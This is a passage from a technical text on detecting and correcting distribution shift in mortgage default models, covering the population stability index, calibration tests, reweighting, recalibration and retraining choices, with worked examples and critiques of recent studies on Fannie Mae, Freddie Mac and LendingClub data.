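To use early missed payments, a lender has to convert them into a default forecast. Suppose 2% of the training loans fell 30 days behind in their first six months and 6% defaulted within 24 months. If 3% of a new cohort falls 30 days behind by the same age, the same three-to-one ratio implies a default rate of 9%. But the ratio depends on conditions such as house prices. When prices are rising, more borrowers who miss a payment can sell before they are 90 days behind. Early delinquencies can reveal a problem a year or more before the default count does, but they give only a rough idea of its size.

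### The population stability index

The most common check on new loans is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of loans with the mix in the training data. The lender divides an input into bins, such as score bands or loan types, and calculates:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of training loans in bin i (the expected share) and aᵢ is the share of new loans in that bin (the actual share). The two factors always have the same sign, so every change in share adds to the index. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change.

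Kiefer and Mayock's shares of purchase loans by type provide two test cases, both with 2006 as the training year.

| Loan type | 2006 share | 2007 share | 2009 share | Added to index, 2007 | Added to index, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no mortgage insurance | 65.6% | 55.3% | 34.3% | 0.018 | 0.203 |
| Conventional, with mortgage insurance | 20.4% | 29.2% | 9.5% | 0.032 | 0.083 |
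| FHA | 9.7% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 0.001 | 0.620 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 4.3% | 4.9% | 8.0% | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Total | | | | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The 2009 value is almost four times the threshold for a substantial change, mostly because FHA lending grew. The 2007 value counts as stable, but the plain logistic model fitted to 2006 loans still missed 37% of the defaults in the 2007 cohort.

Repeating the calculation for other pairs of years shows how loosely the index for loan type is related to the plain model's error.

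| Training cohort | Test cohort | Index for loan type | Conventional reading | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | 0.05 | No substantial change | −37% |
| 2007 | 2008 | 0.39 | Substantial change | +12% |
| 2007 | 2015 | 0.23 | Small change | +363% |
| 2012 | 2016 | 0.19 | Small change | −20% |

The pair with the largest index has the smallest error, because loan type is an input to the model.

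These figures cover only one variable, and a lender would calculate the index for every input. For fixed versus adjustable rates, the index is 0.11 between 2006 and 2007, just enough to count as a small change. But the share of adjustable-rate loans, which were riskier, fell, so a lender who investigated the change would have concluded that the new loans were safer.

### Why tests on inputs can't detect conditional shift

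A test that uses only applicants' characteristics can't detect a change in the risk of each kind of loan if the mix of applicants stays the same, however large the sample or sophisticated the method. Suppose two lenders receive applicants with the same mix of scores, LTVs and incomes, but the risk of each kind of loan has doubled since the training data at one lender and stayed the same at the other. The test will give both lenders the same result. In the notation p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), it depends only on p(x), the distribution of characteristics, and not on p(y | x), the risk given those characteristics.

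Solozobov demonstrated this on about 590,000 card transactions from a fraud dataset by adding artificial changes and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that did not use the outcomes detected every case in which the inputs had changed, but missed the case in which only the relation between inputs and fraud had changed.

Some monitoring software is designed to estimate a model's accuracy without outcomes, by assuming that its predicted probabilities are correct. It therefore can't test calibration, which is whether those probabilities match actual default rates. For the 2007 cohort, such software would have repeated the 2006 model's prediction of about 7.4% defaults, when the actual rate was 11.8%.

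A lender can detect some conditional shifts by monitoring more variables. Tracking each loan's current LTV, for example, would reveal a housing crash long before the affected loans have had 24 months to default.

### Sample size, bins and alternative measures

The conventional cutoffs ignore the number of loans and bins. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that a rescaled version of the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. If the training sample is large, the index then averages about (k − 1)/m for k bins and m new loans. A lender that sorts 90 new loans into ten bins would therefore get an average of about 0.1 from chance alone. With 10,000 new loans in ten bins, chance would push the index above 0.0017 only 5% of the time, so a real change could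 raise the index to many times that value and still count as stable.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured the index's false alarms on census data. He drew daily batches at random from the reference data, so there was no real change to detect, and set the alarm level at 0.2. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it did so on 1.6 of them on average, and with 300, on none.

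The index also depends on the choice of bins. If the lender in the example above had merged the two conventional types into one bin and the two government-backed types into another, the index for 2007 would have been 0.002 instead of 0.05, hiding the move towards insured loans with smaller down payments. If a bin is empty in one period but not in the other, the index is infinite.

In large samples, ordinary significance tests can reject the hypothesis that a population is stable because of changes that hardly matter in practice. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%.

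The review discusses several replacements. The table applies three of them to the mix of loan types.

| Measure | How it works | Suggested alarm level | 2006 to 2007 | 2006 to 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest relative change | Biggest percentage change in any bin's share | Set by the lender | 43% | 399% |
| Effect size | Average change in the bins' shares, each scaled by √(e(1 − e)) and weighted by e | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
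| Overlap | Sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin | None | 90% | 58% |

Overlap is the easiest measure to explain to a manager, who can be told that nine-tenths of the 2007 loans match the 2006 mix. Unlike the index, the effect size would have raised an alarm in 2007, but the alarm would have pointed to the growth of insured conventional loans, which the model already accounted for, and not to the rise in risk.

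Another proposal, the population accuracy index, measures whether the model's average prediction has become less certain for new customers. It can miss a complete change in the data. In a toy example from the review, the values change from −2, 1 and 1 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with no overlap, but the index still indicates no substantial change.

### Training a classifier to tell old loans from new

Checking inputs one at a time can miss changes in how they combine. Suppose half the training loans have low scores, half have high LTVs, and a quarter have both. If those halves stay the same size in later loans, but every loan with a low score now also has a high LTV, then half the loans have both. The stability index is still zero for each input.

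A lender can test for this by mixing old and new loans, labeling each by its period, and training a classifier to predict the label. An AUC close to 0.5 on held-back loans means the classifier can't distinguish the periods. Decision trees could detect the change in this example, but a plain logistic regression, which Singh used with an alarm level of 0.6, would miss it because each input's average is the same in both periods.

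Singh's classifier gave fewer false alarms than the stability index at small batch sizes, but it detected the largest artificial shift, a 20-year change in age, on at most 46% of days. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it on up to 90% of days.

A classifier can distinguish old loans from new ones with a high AUC even if the default model still works. Mortgage rates were over 6% in 2007 and about 3% in 2021, so a classifier given the interest rate could separate loans from those years almost perfectly.

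### How often do alarms come before losses of accuracy?

Researchers have barely measured how often an alarm about changes in a model's inputs precedes a loss of accuracy. The available studies mostly count false alarms or report input changes without connecting them to later errors.

*CredWise* (2026), for example, calculates stability indices for LendingClub, an American online lender whose unsecured personal loans are a common test case. Measured against loans from 2007 to 2016, the index for borrowers' use of their credit limits was 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018, while debt-to-income ratios barely changed. According to the paper, such changes do not show that the model got worse.

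*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) addresses this question more directly, though its simulation is based on mental-health data, a distant field. A classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Alerts on its 22 inputs appeared even before the change began and were unrelated to the size of the change. A detector that used outcomes detected the problem soon after it began, but only if the outcomes arrived immediately. With realistic delays of months to years, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

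Repeated testing makes false alarms hard to avoid. A lender that tests 20 inputs every month at the 5% level runs 480 tests while it waits two years for outcomes, and about 24 of them will raise an alarm by chance.

One response is to act only when a warning about changed inputs coincides with a measured failure. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested such a rule on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. When the inputs have changed moderately, the rule calls for a correction only if calibration has also become poor. This avoids many unnecessary corrections, but the rule does nothing when the inputs have hardly changed, even if calibration has failed. A mortgage lender using it in 2007 could have ignored this kind of error, which mattered most at the time.

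### Comparing predicted and actual defaults

Once defaults arrive, the simplest test is to compare expected with actual defaults separately for each segment, because errors in different segments can cancel out in the total. If a model predicts 100 defaults among FHA loans and 100 among conventional loans, but 150 and 50 occur, its overall error is zero even though its prediction was 33% too low for FHA loans and 100% too high for conventional loans.

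A binomial test shows whether the gap between predicted and actual defaults is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 2% probability of default. If defaults are independent, the expected number is 200, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A one-sided test at the 5% level flags the model if there are 224 or more defaults.

But borrowers share the same economy, so their defaults are not independent. Suppose the true probability of default is 1.5% in good years and 2.5% in bad ones, and each kind of year is equally common. The model's 2% is then right on average. In a bad year, however, about 250 borrowers default, and the test raises an alarm 96% of the time. It almost never raises one in a good year, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 48% instead of 5%, even though the correlation between any two loans' defaults is only about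 0.0013. Testing more loans wouldn't help, because they would all share the same good or bad year.

Whether these are false alarms depends on what the PD is for. They are if the model is meant to predict the average default rate over good and bad years. If the lender uses the PD to set this year's reserves, a prediction of 2% before a year with 2.5% defaults is a real error that the test should flag. A test of a long-run average needs a wider margin, which can be calculated with the single-factor formula for correlated defaults, but a wider margin also lets larger errors pass.

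### Calibration intercept and slope

A finer test separates a change in the overall level of risk from a change in how well the predictions separate risky loans from safe ones. The lender fits a logistic regression of actual outcomes on the model's own log-odds:

log-odds of actual default = α + β × predicted log-odds

A well-calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. If β is 1 but α is negative, every loan's actual odds of default are lower than its predicted odds by the same factor. If β is below 1, the predictions are too spread out. The table shows why a lender needs to check both α and β.

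| Predicted PD | Actual rate if α = −1 and β = 1 | Actual rate if α = −1.5 and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 8.9% |

A model may overpredict defaults among risky loans because default rates have fallen across all loans, or because the gap in default rates between safe and risky loans has narrowed. The overprediction is similar in both cases, so a lender can distinguish them only by checking the model's predictions for safe loans.

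*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on LendingClub loans. The researchers fitted three types of model to loans made in 2013 and applied them to loans made in 2016, when the recorded default rate was 23.3%, up from 15.6%. No model's AUC fell, but across ten groups of loans sorted by predicted risk, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates was 7 to 8 percentage points. Changing only the intercept removed 64% to 93% of this gap.

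The researchers could not tell what had caused the higher default rate. The dataset leaves out loans that were still being repaid, and a recent loan that has already ended is more likely to have ended badly. Leaving those loans out may therefore explain part of the apparent rise in risk. The researchers also artificially altered some outcomes to test how large a change had to be for their audit to detect it. The audit responded clearly only to the largest change, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for random forests.

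A slope also can't show which input's effect has changed. In the earlier example of four invented loans, the unequal shift weakened the effect of LTV but not of credit score. The fitted slope for those loans is about 0.57, a clear warning. But correcting the predictions with that slope and the matching intercept gives loan B about 3% and loan C about 4%, when their true risks are 4.7% and 2.2%. To find the cause, the lender needs to compare predictions with outcomes by LTV and credit score.

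### Monitoring the slope while the level moves

Shared economic shocks mainly affect how many loans default, so a test can avoid their effect by looking only at which loans default. Xu (2026) develops this idea for mortgage prepayments in *Which Loans, Not How Many*. Suppose a model gives one loan a 20% chance of prepaying and another a 2% chance, and exactly one of them prepays. The chance that it is the first loan is 92% if the slope is 1 and 78% if the slope is 0.5. A refinancing wave that multiplies both loans' odds by the same factor doesn't change these figures, because it shifts only the intercept, which cancels out.

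Xu's main test combines this evidence month by month and limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This solves the repeated-testing problem as long as a shock affects all loans equally, which a housing crash in Florida alone would not do.

The study also shows why a chart of monthly AUC can mislead. Xu took real Freddie Mac loans and the real number of prepayments each month, then simulated which loans would prepay if the slope never changed. For a model refitted every January, the simulation reproduced 78% of the variation in monthly AUC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to 2025. The uncertainty is wide (57% to 100% for the earlier period), but most of the variation apparently came from the mix of loans, the number of prepayments and chance. In a separate simulation with a constant slope and a changing mix, AUC charts and stability indices at standard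 industry thresholds raised alarms in nearly every run.

A more reliable test takes longer to detect a change. Xu simulated a portfolio of 4,000 loans in which the slope fell sharply, to 0.55, and a related version of the test took a median of 45 months to detect the fall. A simpler chart took 16 months, but it also raised alarms in 81% of runs in which only the level of prepayments had risen. Prepayments are recorded immediately and are much more common than defaults, so a lender monitoring defaults would probably need a larger portfolio or more time.

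### Dividing a loss of accuracy into its causes

Outcome-based alarms can also be misread. In tests on synthetic data, *What Changed?* (2026) found that detectors based on a model's errors raised alarms when only the mix of inputs had changed, which could lead a user to retrain the model for the wrong reason. Several methods therefore estimate how much of a loss of accuracy comes from changes in the mix and how much from changes in risk.

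One of them, by Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, asks how much accuracy would change if only one part of the data had changed. Suppose a model correctly predicted default rates of 1% for safe loans and 5% for risky ones, and the training mix was 80% safe. Later, the mix becomes 50–50 and both default rates double. The model now misses defaults as follows:

| What changes | Defaults missed per 1,000 loans |
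|---|---|
| Only the mix | 0 |
| Only the risk | 18 |
| Both | 30 |

The researchers divide the total with Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. The change in mix adds no missed defaults if it happens first and 12 if it happens second, so its share is 6, and the share for the change in risk is the other 24. The change in mix would have caused no error on its own, but a lender might conclude from these shares that it caused a fifth of the problem.

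The lender can estimate the "only the mix" row from real data by reweighting the old loans to match the new mix. In this example, each safe loan gets a weight of 0.625 (50/80) and each risky one a weight of 2.5 (50/20). This doesn't work if the new portfolio contains loans unlike any in the old one, so *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares risks only among the kinds of loan that appear in both periods.

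A lender may also want to know which input is responsible. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) extends the division to single variables. It notes that its method resembles the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to divide a difference between two groups into differences in characteristics and differences in outcomes for people with the same characteristics. The earlier split of the fall in default rates between 2007 and 2015 used the same logic. All these methods need loan outcomes, so they can explain a failure only after it has happened.

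### Which predictions changed between 2006 and 2010?

Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), of the company Stratyfy, applied a more readable diagnostic method to Fannie Mae mortgages in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*. The method describes the difference between two models as a short list of rules.

Researchers fitted one set of boosted trees to loans from the second quarter of 2006 and another to loans from the second quarter of 2010. They then scored the 2010 loans with both models and fitted 15 simple rules, plus a constant, to the difference between the two scores. Each rule adds or subtracts points. Negative points mean that loans of that kind were riskier, relative to other loans, than the 2006 model predicted. The units are arbitrary, so only the signs and relative sizes matter.

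| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Interest rate from 5.25% to just under 6% | −2.92 |
| Credit score below 706 | −1.98 |
| Single-family home | −1.05 |
| Interest rate of 6% or more | −0.97 |
| Combined LTV of 80% or more | −0.91 |
| DTI of 43% or more | −0.87 |
| Combined LTV below 55% | +0.33 |
| Mortgage insurance covering at least 9% | +1.50 |
| Constant, applied to every loan | +1.71 |

Raw default rates can fall even when comparable borrowers become riskier. In the low-score group (scores below 706), the default rate fell from 6.36% in 2006 to 2.77% in 2010. The 2006 model predicted only 2.4% for the 2010 borrowers because their other characteristics were better. If that model was well calibrated for this group in 2006, the better mix of borrowers lowered the default rate by about 4 percentage points, and higher risk among comparable borrowers added back about 0.4.

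The researchers interpret this as a real decline in the creditworthiness of low-score borrowers, but falling interest rates could also explain it. A rate of 5.5% was below average in 2006 and probably a sign of a strong borrower, but it was above average by 2010, when typical rates were about 5%. The 2006 model would therefore have treated many 2010 borrowers as safer than they were because rates had fallen. The largest penalty in the table, for rates between 5.25% and 6%, fits this explanation. Refitting both models with the difference between each loan's rate and the market rate at the time would show how much of the apparent deterioration remains. The gap for low-score borrowers, 2.4% against 2.77%, is also small enough that its margin of error matters, and the paper doesn't give one.

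## Which corrections work, and for which kind of shift?

Subtracting about 1.6 from every 2015 loan's predicted log-odds would have made the 2007 model predict the right number of defaults. But nobody could calculate that figure until the end of 2017, when the 24-month window closed for the last of those loans. The corrected model would still have assigned too much of the risk to borrowers with small down payments. Corrections that change more of the model can fix more errors, but they need more data or a stronger assumption about what has stayed the same.

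### Recalibration

Recalibration keeps the old model and changes how the lender converts its output into a probability:

log-odds of new PD = α + β × log-odds of old PD

Lenders also use this formula to test calibration, but here they apply the fitted α and β to later predictions. In the simplest version, they keep β at 1 and choose the α that makes predicted defaults match recent actual defaults.

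The 2007 model's average prediction for 2015 purchase loans was 6.6%, and 1.4% defaulted:

ln(0.066 / 0.934) = −2.65

ln(0.014 / 0.986) = −4.25

α ≈ −4.25 − (−2.65) = −1.6

An α of −1.6 divides every loan's odds of default by about five. That is the right correction if every loan's odds really did fall by the same factor. Suppose instead that the effect of LTV changed too. Half of the new loans have high LTVs and half have low ones. In the old model, the high-LTV loans have 7.6 times the odds of default of the low-LTV loans, but among the new loans they have only 2.1 times the odds. (These are the multiples for the highest and lowest LTVs in Kiefer and Mayock's 2007 and 2015 weights.)

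| Loans | Old model | After a new intercept | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low LTV | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| High LTV | 11.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| All | 6.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The total is right, but the model now misses almost two-thirds of the defaults among low-LTV loans and predicts about 30% too many among high-LTV loans. (Because the loans differ in risk, the exact shift here is −1.64.)

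A slope β of 0.37 would fix both groups, since 7.6 to the power of 0.37 is about 2.1. But the same slope shrinks the effect of every input, so it would also cut the odds multiple for a lower credit score from 4.4 to 1.7, further from the 2015 figure of 6.5.

The lender could instead fit a separate intercept for each LTV band, but each extra intercept requires additional recent defaults. When defaults are rare, the standard error of a new intercept is about 1/√D, where D is the number of defaults. With 100 defaults, the 95% margin is roughly 20% of the odds in either direction. If those defaults were split equally among four bands, each band would have 25, and its margin would run from 32% too low to 48% too high.

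The lender also has to use old outcomes. In January 2015, the latest cohort with complete outcomes was 2012. The largest overprediction of 2012 purchase defaults in Kiefer and Mayock's grid was 225%, almost certainly by the 2007 model. Recalibrating that model to the 2012 outcomes would have reduced its 2015 error from 363% to about 42%. A plain logistic model fitted from scratch to the 2012 loans had a 2015 error of no more than 5%. But that cohort contained almost 20,000 defaults, far more than most individual lenders would have.

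Isotonic regression is a more flexible form of recalibration that replaces the formula with a step function. It sorts loans by predicted PD and finds the non-decreasing sequence of default rates closest to the outcomes. Suppose three equally large groups have predicted PDs of 1%, 2% and 3%, and actual default rates of 0.5%, 0.9% and 0.7%. The method leaves the first group at 0.5% and merges the other two at 0.8%. It can correct a curved error, but it can't rank a loan above one that the old model rated as riskier, so it can't fix a ranking that is wrong because LTV's effect has changed.

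### Reweighting old loans to resemble new ones

A lender that knows the characteristics of its new loans, but not yet their outcomes, can refit the model with more weight on the old loans that resemble them. The weight on a loan with characteristics x is:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

If FHA loans have gone from 10% of the portfolio to 50%, each old FHA loan counts five times. To see what this achieves, let L(x, y) be the penalty for the model's error on a loan with characteristics x and outcome y. The weighted average penalty over the old loans is:

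Σ p_old(x) p_old(y | x) × [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × L(x, y)

= Σ p_new(x) p_old(y | x) × L(x, y)

The second line uses the new mix of loans but the old risk for each kind of loan. It equals the average penalty on the new loans for every L only if p_old(y | x) = p_new(y | x), which is the definition of covariate shift.

Reweighting would therefore have done little for the 2007 model. That model already adjusts for the mix through its inputs, which is why it predicted 6.6% for the 2015 loans rather than the 2007 rate of 11.8%. Reweighting would have given roughly the same 6.6%. It helps when the model's formula is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, because it makes the line fit best where most of the new loans are.

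Unequal weights also waste data. A common measure of how many equally weighted loans would carry the same information is:

Effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If a lender weights Kiefer and Mayock's 734,438 purchase loans from 2006 to match the 2009 mix of loan types, the effective sample falls to about 264,000, or 36%. Loan type is a single input, and the effective sample shrinks further as the lender matches more of them. If half of the new loans resemble only 0.5% of the old ones, each of those old loans gets a weight of 100, and 100,000 old loans carry about as much information as 2,000.

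When a model has many inputs, lenders usually estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old loans from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an old loan a probability q of being new, the loan's weight is q / (1 − q). Raising q from 98% to 99% raises the weight from 49 to 99, so an error of one percentage point can about double a loan's influence. Capping the weights limits this problem but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. Reweighting also can't correct for new loans that are unlike any old ones.

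### Applicants the lender turned down

Lenders never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people with a credit score of 620 apply for a mortgage. Two hundred have large savings and a 2% chance of default, and the other 800 have a 12% chance. A careful loan officer approves only the savers, so the lender's records show a 2% default rate for a score of 620. If those records omit savings and the lender later lets software approve everyone with that score, 10% will default.

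Reweighting can't correct this, because the approved and rejected applicants look identical in the data. It would work if the lender had based its decisions only on recorded facts and had approved at least some applicants of every kind.

Reject inference fills in the missing outcomes. The simplest method assumes that rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same recorded characteristics, which is false in this example. Credit-bureau records are better evidence because they show how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those lenders may have offered different terms. A lender can also approve a small random sample of the people it would normally reject, accepting extra losses to learn how they repay.

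Crisis-era loans partly fill the gap in data on rejected applicants, because boom lenders approved many people whom later lenders would have rejected. Dropping those loans to remove outdated risk levels also removes much of the evidence on borrowers with low scores. Records that cover many lenders also help, since someone rejected by one lender may have borrowed from another.

### A simulated test of weights and calibration

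In *Incorporating data drift to perform survival analysis on credit risk*, Peng and Lessmann (2026) tested both reweighting and isotonic regression on Freddie Mac mortgage data to which they added artificial shifts. For the sudden shift, they raised interest rates by one percentage point and current LTVs by 20% partway through the records, and changed payment outcomes so that the share of loans behind on payments rose from 2.5% to 10%. They counted even one missed payment as a default, and their models predicted whether a loan would default within 12 months.

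The table gives results for their 2020 data. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Version of the logistic model, sudden shift | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| With a measure of repayment behaviour | 0.805 | 0.186 |
| Same, with more weight on later records | 0.806 | 0.105 |
| Same, with weights from an old-or-new classifier | 0.806 | 0.105 |
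| With a separate intercept for each loan age | 0.812 | 0.182 |
| Same, with isotonic regression | 0.812 | 0.102 |

Weighting and isotonic regression both greatly improved the probabilities and barely affected the ranking. But the test can't show that they corrected a shift, because Peng and Lessmann assigned loans to the training and test groups at random. Both groups therefore had the same mix of loans and the same changes, and the correct classifier weight was about 1 for every loan. Two quite different weighting schemes also produced the same scores, which suggests that the improvement came from something they shared.

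The unweighted logistic model was probably badly calibrated for reasons unrelated to the shift. Another model in the study ranked loans hardly better than chance (an AUC of 0.533), yet its Brier score was 0.140, well below the logistic model's 0.186. The poor calibration may have come from giving rare outcomes extra weight during training, which inflates predicted probabilities. The experiment supports using isotonic regression to correct distorted probabilities, but only when the lender has outcomes from the same conditions.

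### Training on good years and bad years together

If each year's weights are wrong for other years, a lender can pool many years to get average weights. Kiefer and Mayock tested this by leaving out one cohort at a time, training on the other 12, and predicting defaults in the one left out. The table shows the expected-versus-actual errors for purchase loans.

| Cohort left out | Plain logistic | Logistic with actual economic changes | Random forest with actual economic changes |
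|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | +94% | −14% | +114% |
| 2007 | −55% | −4% | +216% |
| 2009 | +17% | +32% | +189% |
| 2012 | +68% | −1% | +4% |
| 2015 | +111% | +32% | −27% |
| 2016 | +62% | +5% | −86% |
| Average size of error, all 13 cohorts | 61% | 14% | 102% |

Pooling made the plain logistic model steadier but still inaccurate. Its error for 2015 loans was 111%, compared with 363% for the model trained only on 2007 loans. About 4.4% of all purchase loans in the data defaulted, so a pooled model without economic inputs tends to predict too many defaults in good years and too few in bad ones.

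The second column shows the study's most encouraging result. Given the true path of house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates, the pooled model's error stayed between −16% and +32% for every purchase cohort. Models trained on a single year had much larger errors with the same inputs. The pooled model probably does better because it can learn the effect of prices from both booms and crashes. The average price change ranges from −12% to +21% across cohorts, while price changes within one cohort vary only from county to county.

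The results for refinancings are less clear. The pooled model with economic inputs predicted 79% too few defaults in 2007 and 563% too many in 2015, when its error was more than twice that of the plain pooled model. The two logistic models also have published errors for 2006 and 2007 refinancings that are identical to two decimal places. This is very unlikely for models with different inputs, so the table may contain a copying error.

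No lender could have used these pooled models at the time, because their training data included loans made after the ones they were tested on. The test is also easier than a new crash would be, because the model for 2007 loans was trained on the 2006 and 2008 cohorts, and many borrowers in those cohorts went through the same months of falling prices. Leaving out all the cohorts from 2005 to 2009 would show more clearly whether a pooled model works in a crash that isn't in its training data.

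Pooling changed the random forest's errors substantially, although Kiefer and Mayock describe the effect as small in their introduction. For 2007 loans, the forests trained on single years had errors between −96% and +55%, while the pooled forest's error was +216%. Pooling did prevent the most extreme underpredictions. The researchers again counted loans above a 70% voting cutoff instead of adding up probabilities, so little can be inferred from these results about how well a calibrated forest would do.

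### How many years of history to use

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Time Series Feature Redundancy Paradox*, conclude that using recent data alone works better than pooling it with older data. They used Freddie Mac records from 2012 to 2022 to predict, from five months of a loan's history, whether its next payment would be late. As they lengthened the data window from one year to ten, the AUC of a logistic regression fell from 0.858 to 0.803, and that of their best model, a transformer neural network, fell from 0.895 to 0.823. Cutting the number of inputs from 26 to 10 also helped slightly.

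The comparison is seriously flawed because the models were tested on different loans. The scores are averages from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained on part of a window and tested on the rest. The one-year window contains only 2022 records, so its models were tested only on 2022 loans, while the ten-year models were also tested on loans from earlier years. Late payments may have been easier to predict in 2022. The paper also describes 2022 as a held-out test year, which can't be true of a model trained on 2022 data. A fair test would score every model on the same loans and change only the training window. Since the data start in 2012, the study can't show whether crisis loans help or hurt.

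The choice involves a trade-off that a simple formula captures. Suppose the overall level of risk drifts by δ log-odds a year in one direction, and a lender has D defaults a year. It estimates the level from its latest n complete cohorts, which are on average a years older than the loans it wants to score. Then:

Expected squared error ≈ (δ × a)² + 1 / (n × D)

Adding older cohorts increases the error from drift (the first term) and reduces the sampling error (the second). With a 24-month default window, the newest complete cohort is about three years old, so the average age of the data, a, is 3 years for one cohort and 3.5 for two. If risk drifts by 0.05 a year, a lender with 100 defaults a year does best with one cohort, which gives an expected squared error of 0.033, compared with 0.036 for two. A lender with 20 defaults a year does best with two cohorts, which give an error of 0.056,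 compared with 0.073 for one.

The best length of training history can also differ between parts of the same model. The credit score's weight was fairly steady in Kiefer and Mayock's regressions, so a lender loses little by estimating it from all years, including the crisis. The weight on LTV and the overall level of risk were much less stable, so it is reasonable to replace LTV at closing with a measure of current equity where possible and to set the intercept from recent outcomes.

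### Retraining and updating

Regular retraining helps when conditions change slowly but can do harm after a sudden change. A lender that refits its model every January uses loans made three years earlier. This would have worked well in 2015, because the 2012 and 2015 cohorts were similar. In 2010, the lender would have used the 2007 cohort. The plain model fitted to that cohort almost certainly produced the largest overprediction of 2010 purchase defaults in Kiefer and Mayock's grid, 148%. Besides overpredicting defaults after a crisis, a lender on this schedule underpredicts them as one begins.

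Hazard models can shorten the wait, because they learn from every loan still active in the latest month or year, including old loans. Kündig and Sigrist go further and let the level of risk vary by place and time:

PD for the coming year = f(F(x) + b(t, s))

F(x) is the usual score from the loan's characteristics, f turns it into a probability, and b(t, s) is a hidden local effect at time t and place s. The model estimates b from how many more or fewer loans default in an area than their characteristics imply, and assumes that nearby places and years have similar values.

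Suppose an area's local effect is +0.5 log-odds this year, and the correlation between one year's effect and the next is 0.8. With no other information, the forecast for next year is 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.4, which raises every local loan's odds of default by 49%. The forecast for the year after is +0.32, and the correction keeps shrinking towards zero unless new defaults renew it.

In Kündig and Sigrist's Freddie Mac data, adding local effects made default predictions more accurate, and combining them with boosted trees helped further. The improvement was fairly small for individual loans, but for the whole portfolio, the models with both features came almost $1 billion closer than linear models to actual average losses at the start and end of the 2008 crisis. A local effect works like an automatic intercept correction for each area. It can't adjust before local defaults start to change, and it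 doesn't change the weight on LTV.

Other models update with every new record. A Hoeffding adaptive tree grows as outcomes arrive and replaces branches that have become inaccurate. An adaptive random forest trains a replacement tree in the background when one of its trees starts making more errors. In Peng and Lessmann's three simulated shifts, these two methods had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.62, compared with 0.66 to 0.83 for ordinary boosted trees. Peng and Lessmann think that rare and delayed defaults make the methods overreact to noise or miss slow changes. They also split the loans randomly, which suits ordinary models better than methods meant to learn from records in time order.

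### Unemployment and house prices in survival models

A survival model is a hazard model that adds up risk over a loan's life, so it can let the economy change the risk of a loan after closing. A typical monthly version is:

log-odds of default this month = F(age of loan) + β × characteristics + γ₁ × unemployment + γ₂ × change in house prices

To get a 24-month PD, the lender calculates the chance that the loan is still active at the start of each month, multiplies it by that month's default probability, and adds up the 24 results. Prepayments lower the PD because a repaid loan can no longer default. Suppose 0.3% of active loans default each month. If another 2% prepay each month, the 24-month PD is 5.6%. If mortgage rates rise and prepayments slow to 0.5% a month, the PD rises to 6.6%, even though borrowers are no more likely to default in any given month. In a model that predicts only the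 24-month outcome, this would look like a change in credit risk.

Economic inputs correct for the part of conditional shift that follows measured prices and unemployment, but not for a payment pause or changes in how carefully lenders check borrowers. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ are also estimated from less evidence than the number of loans suggests. Every loan in a given month faces the same national unemployment rate, so a million loans observed through a single crisis show the effect of national unemployment in that crisis only. County figures add variation, but counties with rising unemployment may also differ in other ways.

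The lender also needs a forecast, whereas the pooled model's average error of 14% on purchase loans came from using actual economic changes.

### Tan's boom-to-crisis experiments

The way economic data enter a model can matter as much as whether they are included at all. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) trained models on Fannie Mae loans made in 2004 and 2005 and tested them on loans made from 2007 to 2009. When a loan was 12 months old, each model predicted whether it would fall 90 days behind in the next 24 months. The default rate was 1.3% for 2004 loans and 9.8% for 2007 loans.

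The baseline model used boosted trees. Its inputs were the usual facts at closing and six summaries of the borrower's monthly record, such as how far behind the payments were. Tan then tried two ways of adding two published series, the national unemployment rate and the change in house prices over a year.

The first was to give them to the trees as ordinary inputs. The second was to let them control how the model summarised each borrower's payment history. A simplified version of the summary is:

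memory this month = a × memory last month + c × severity of this month's arrears

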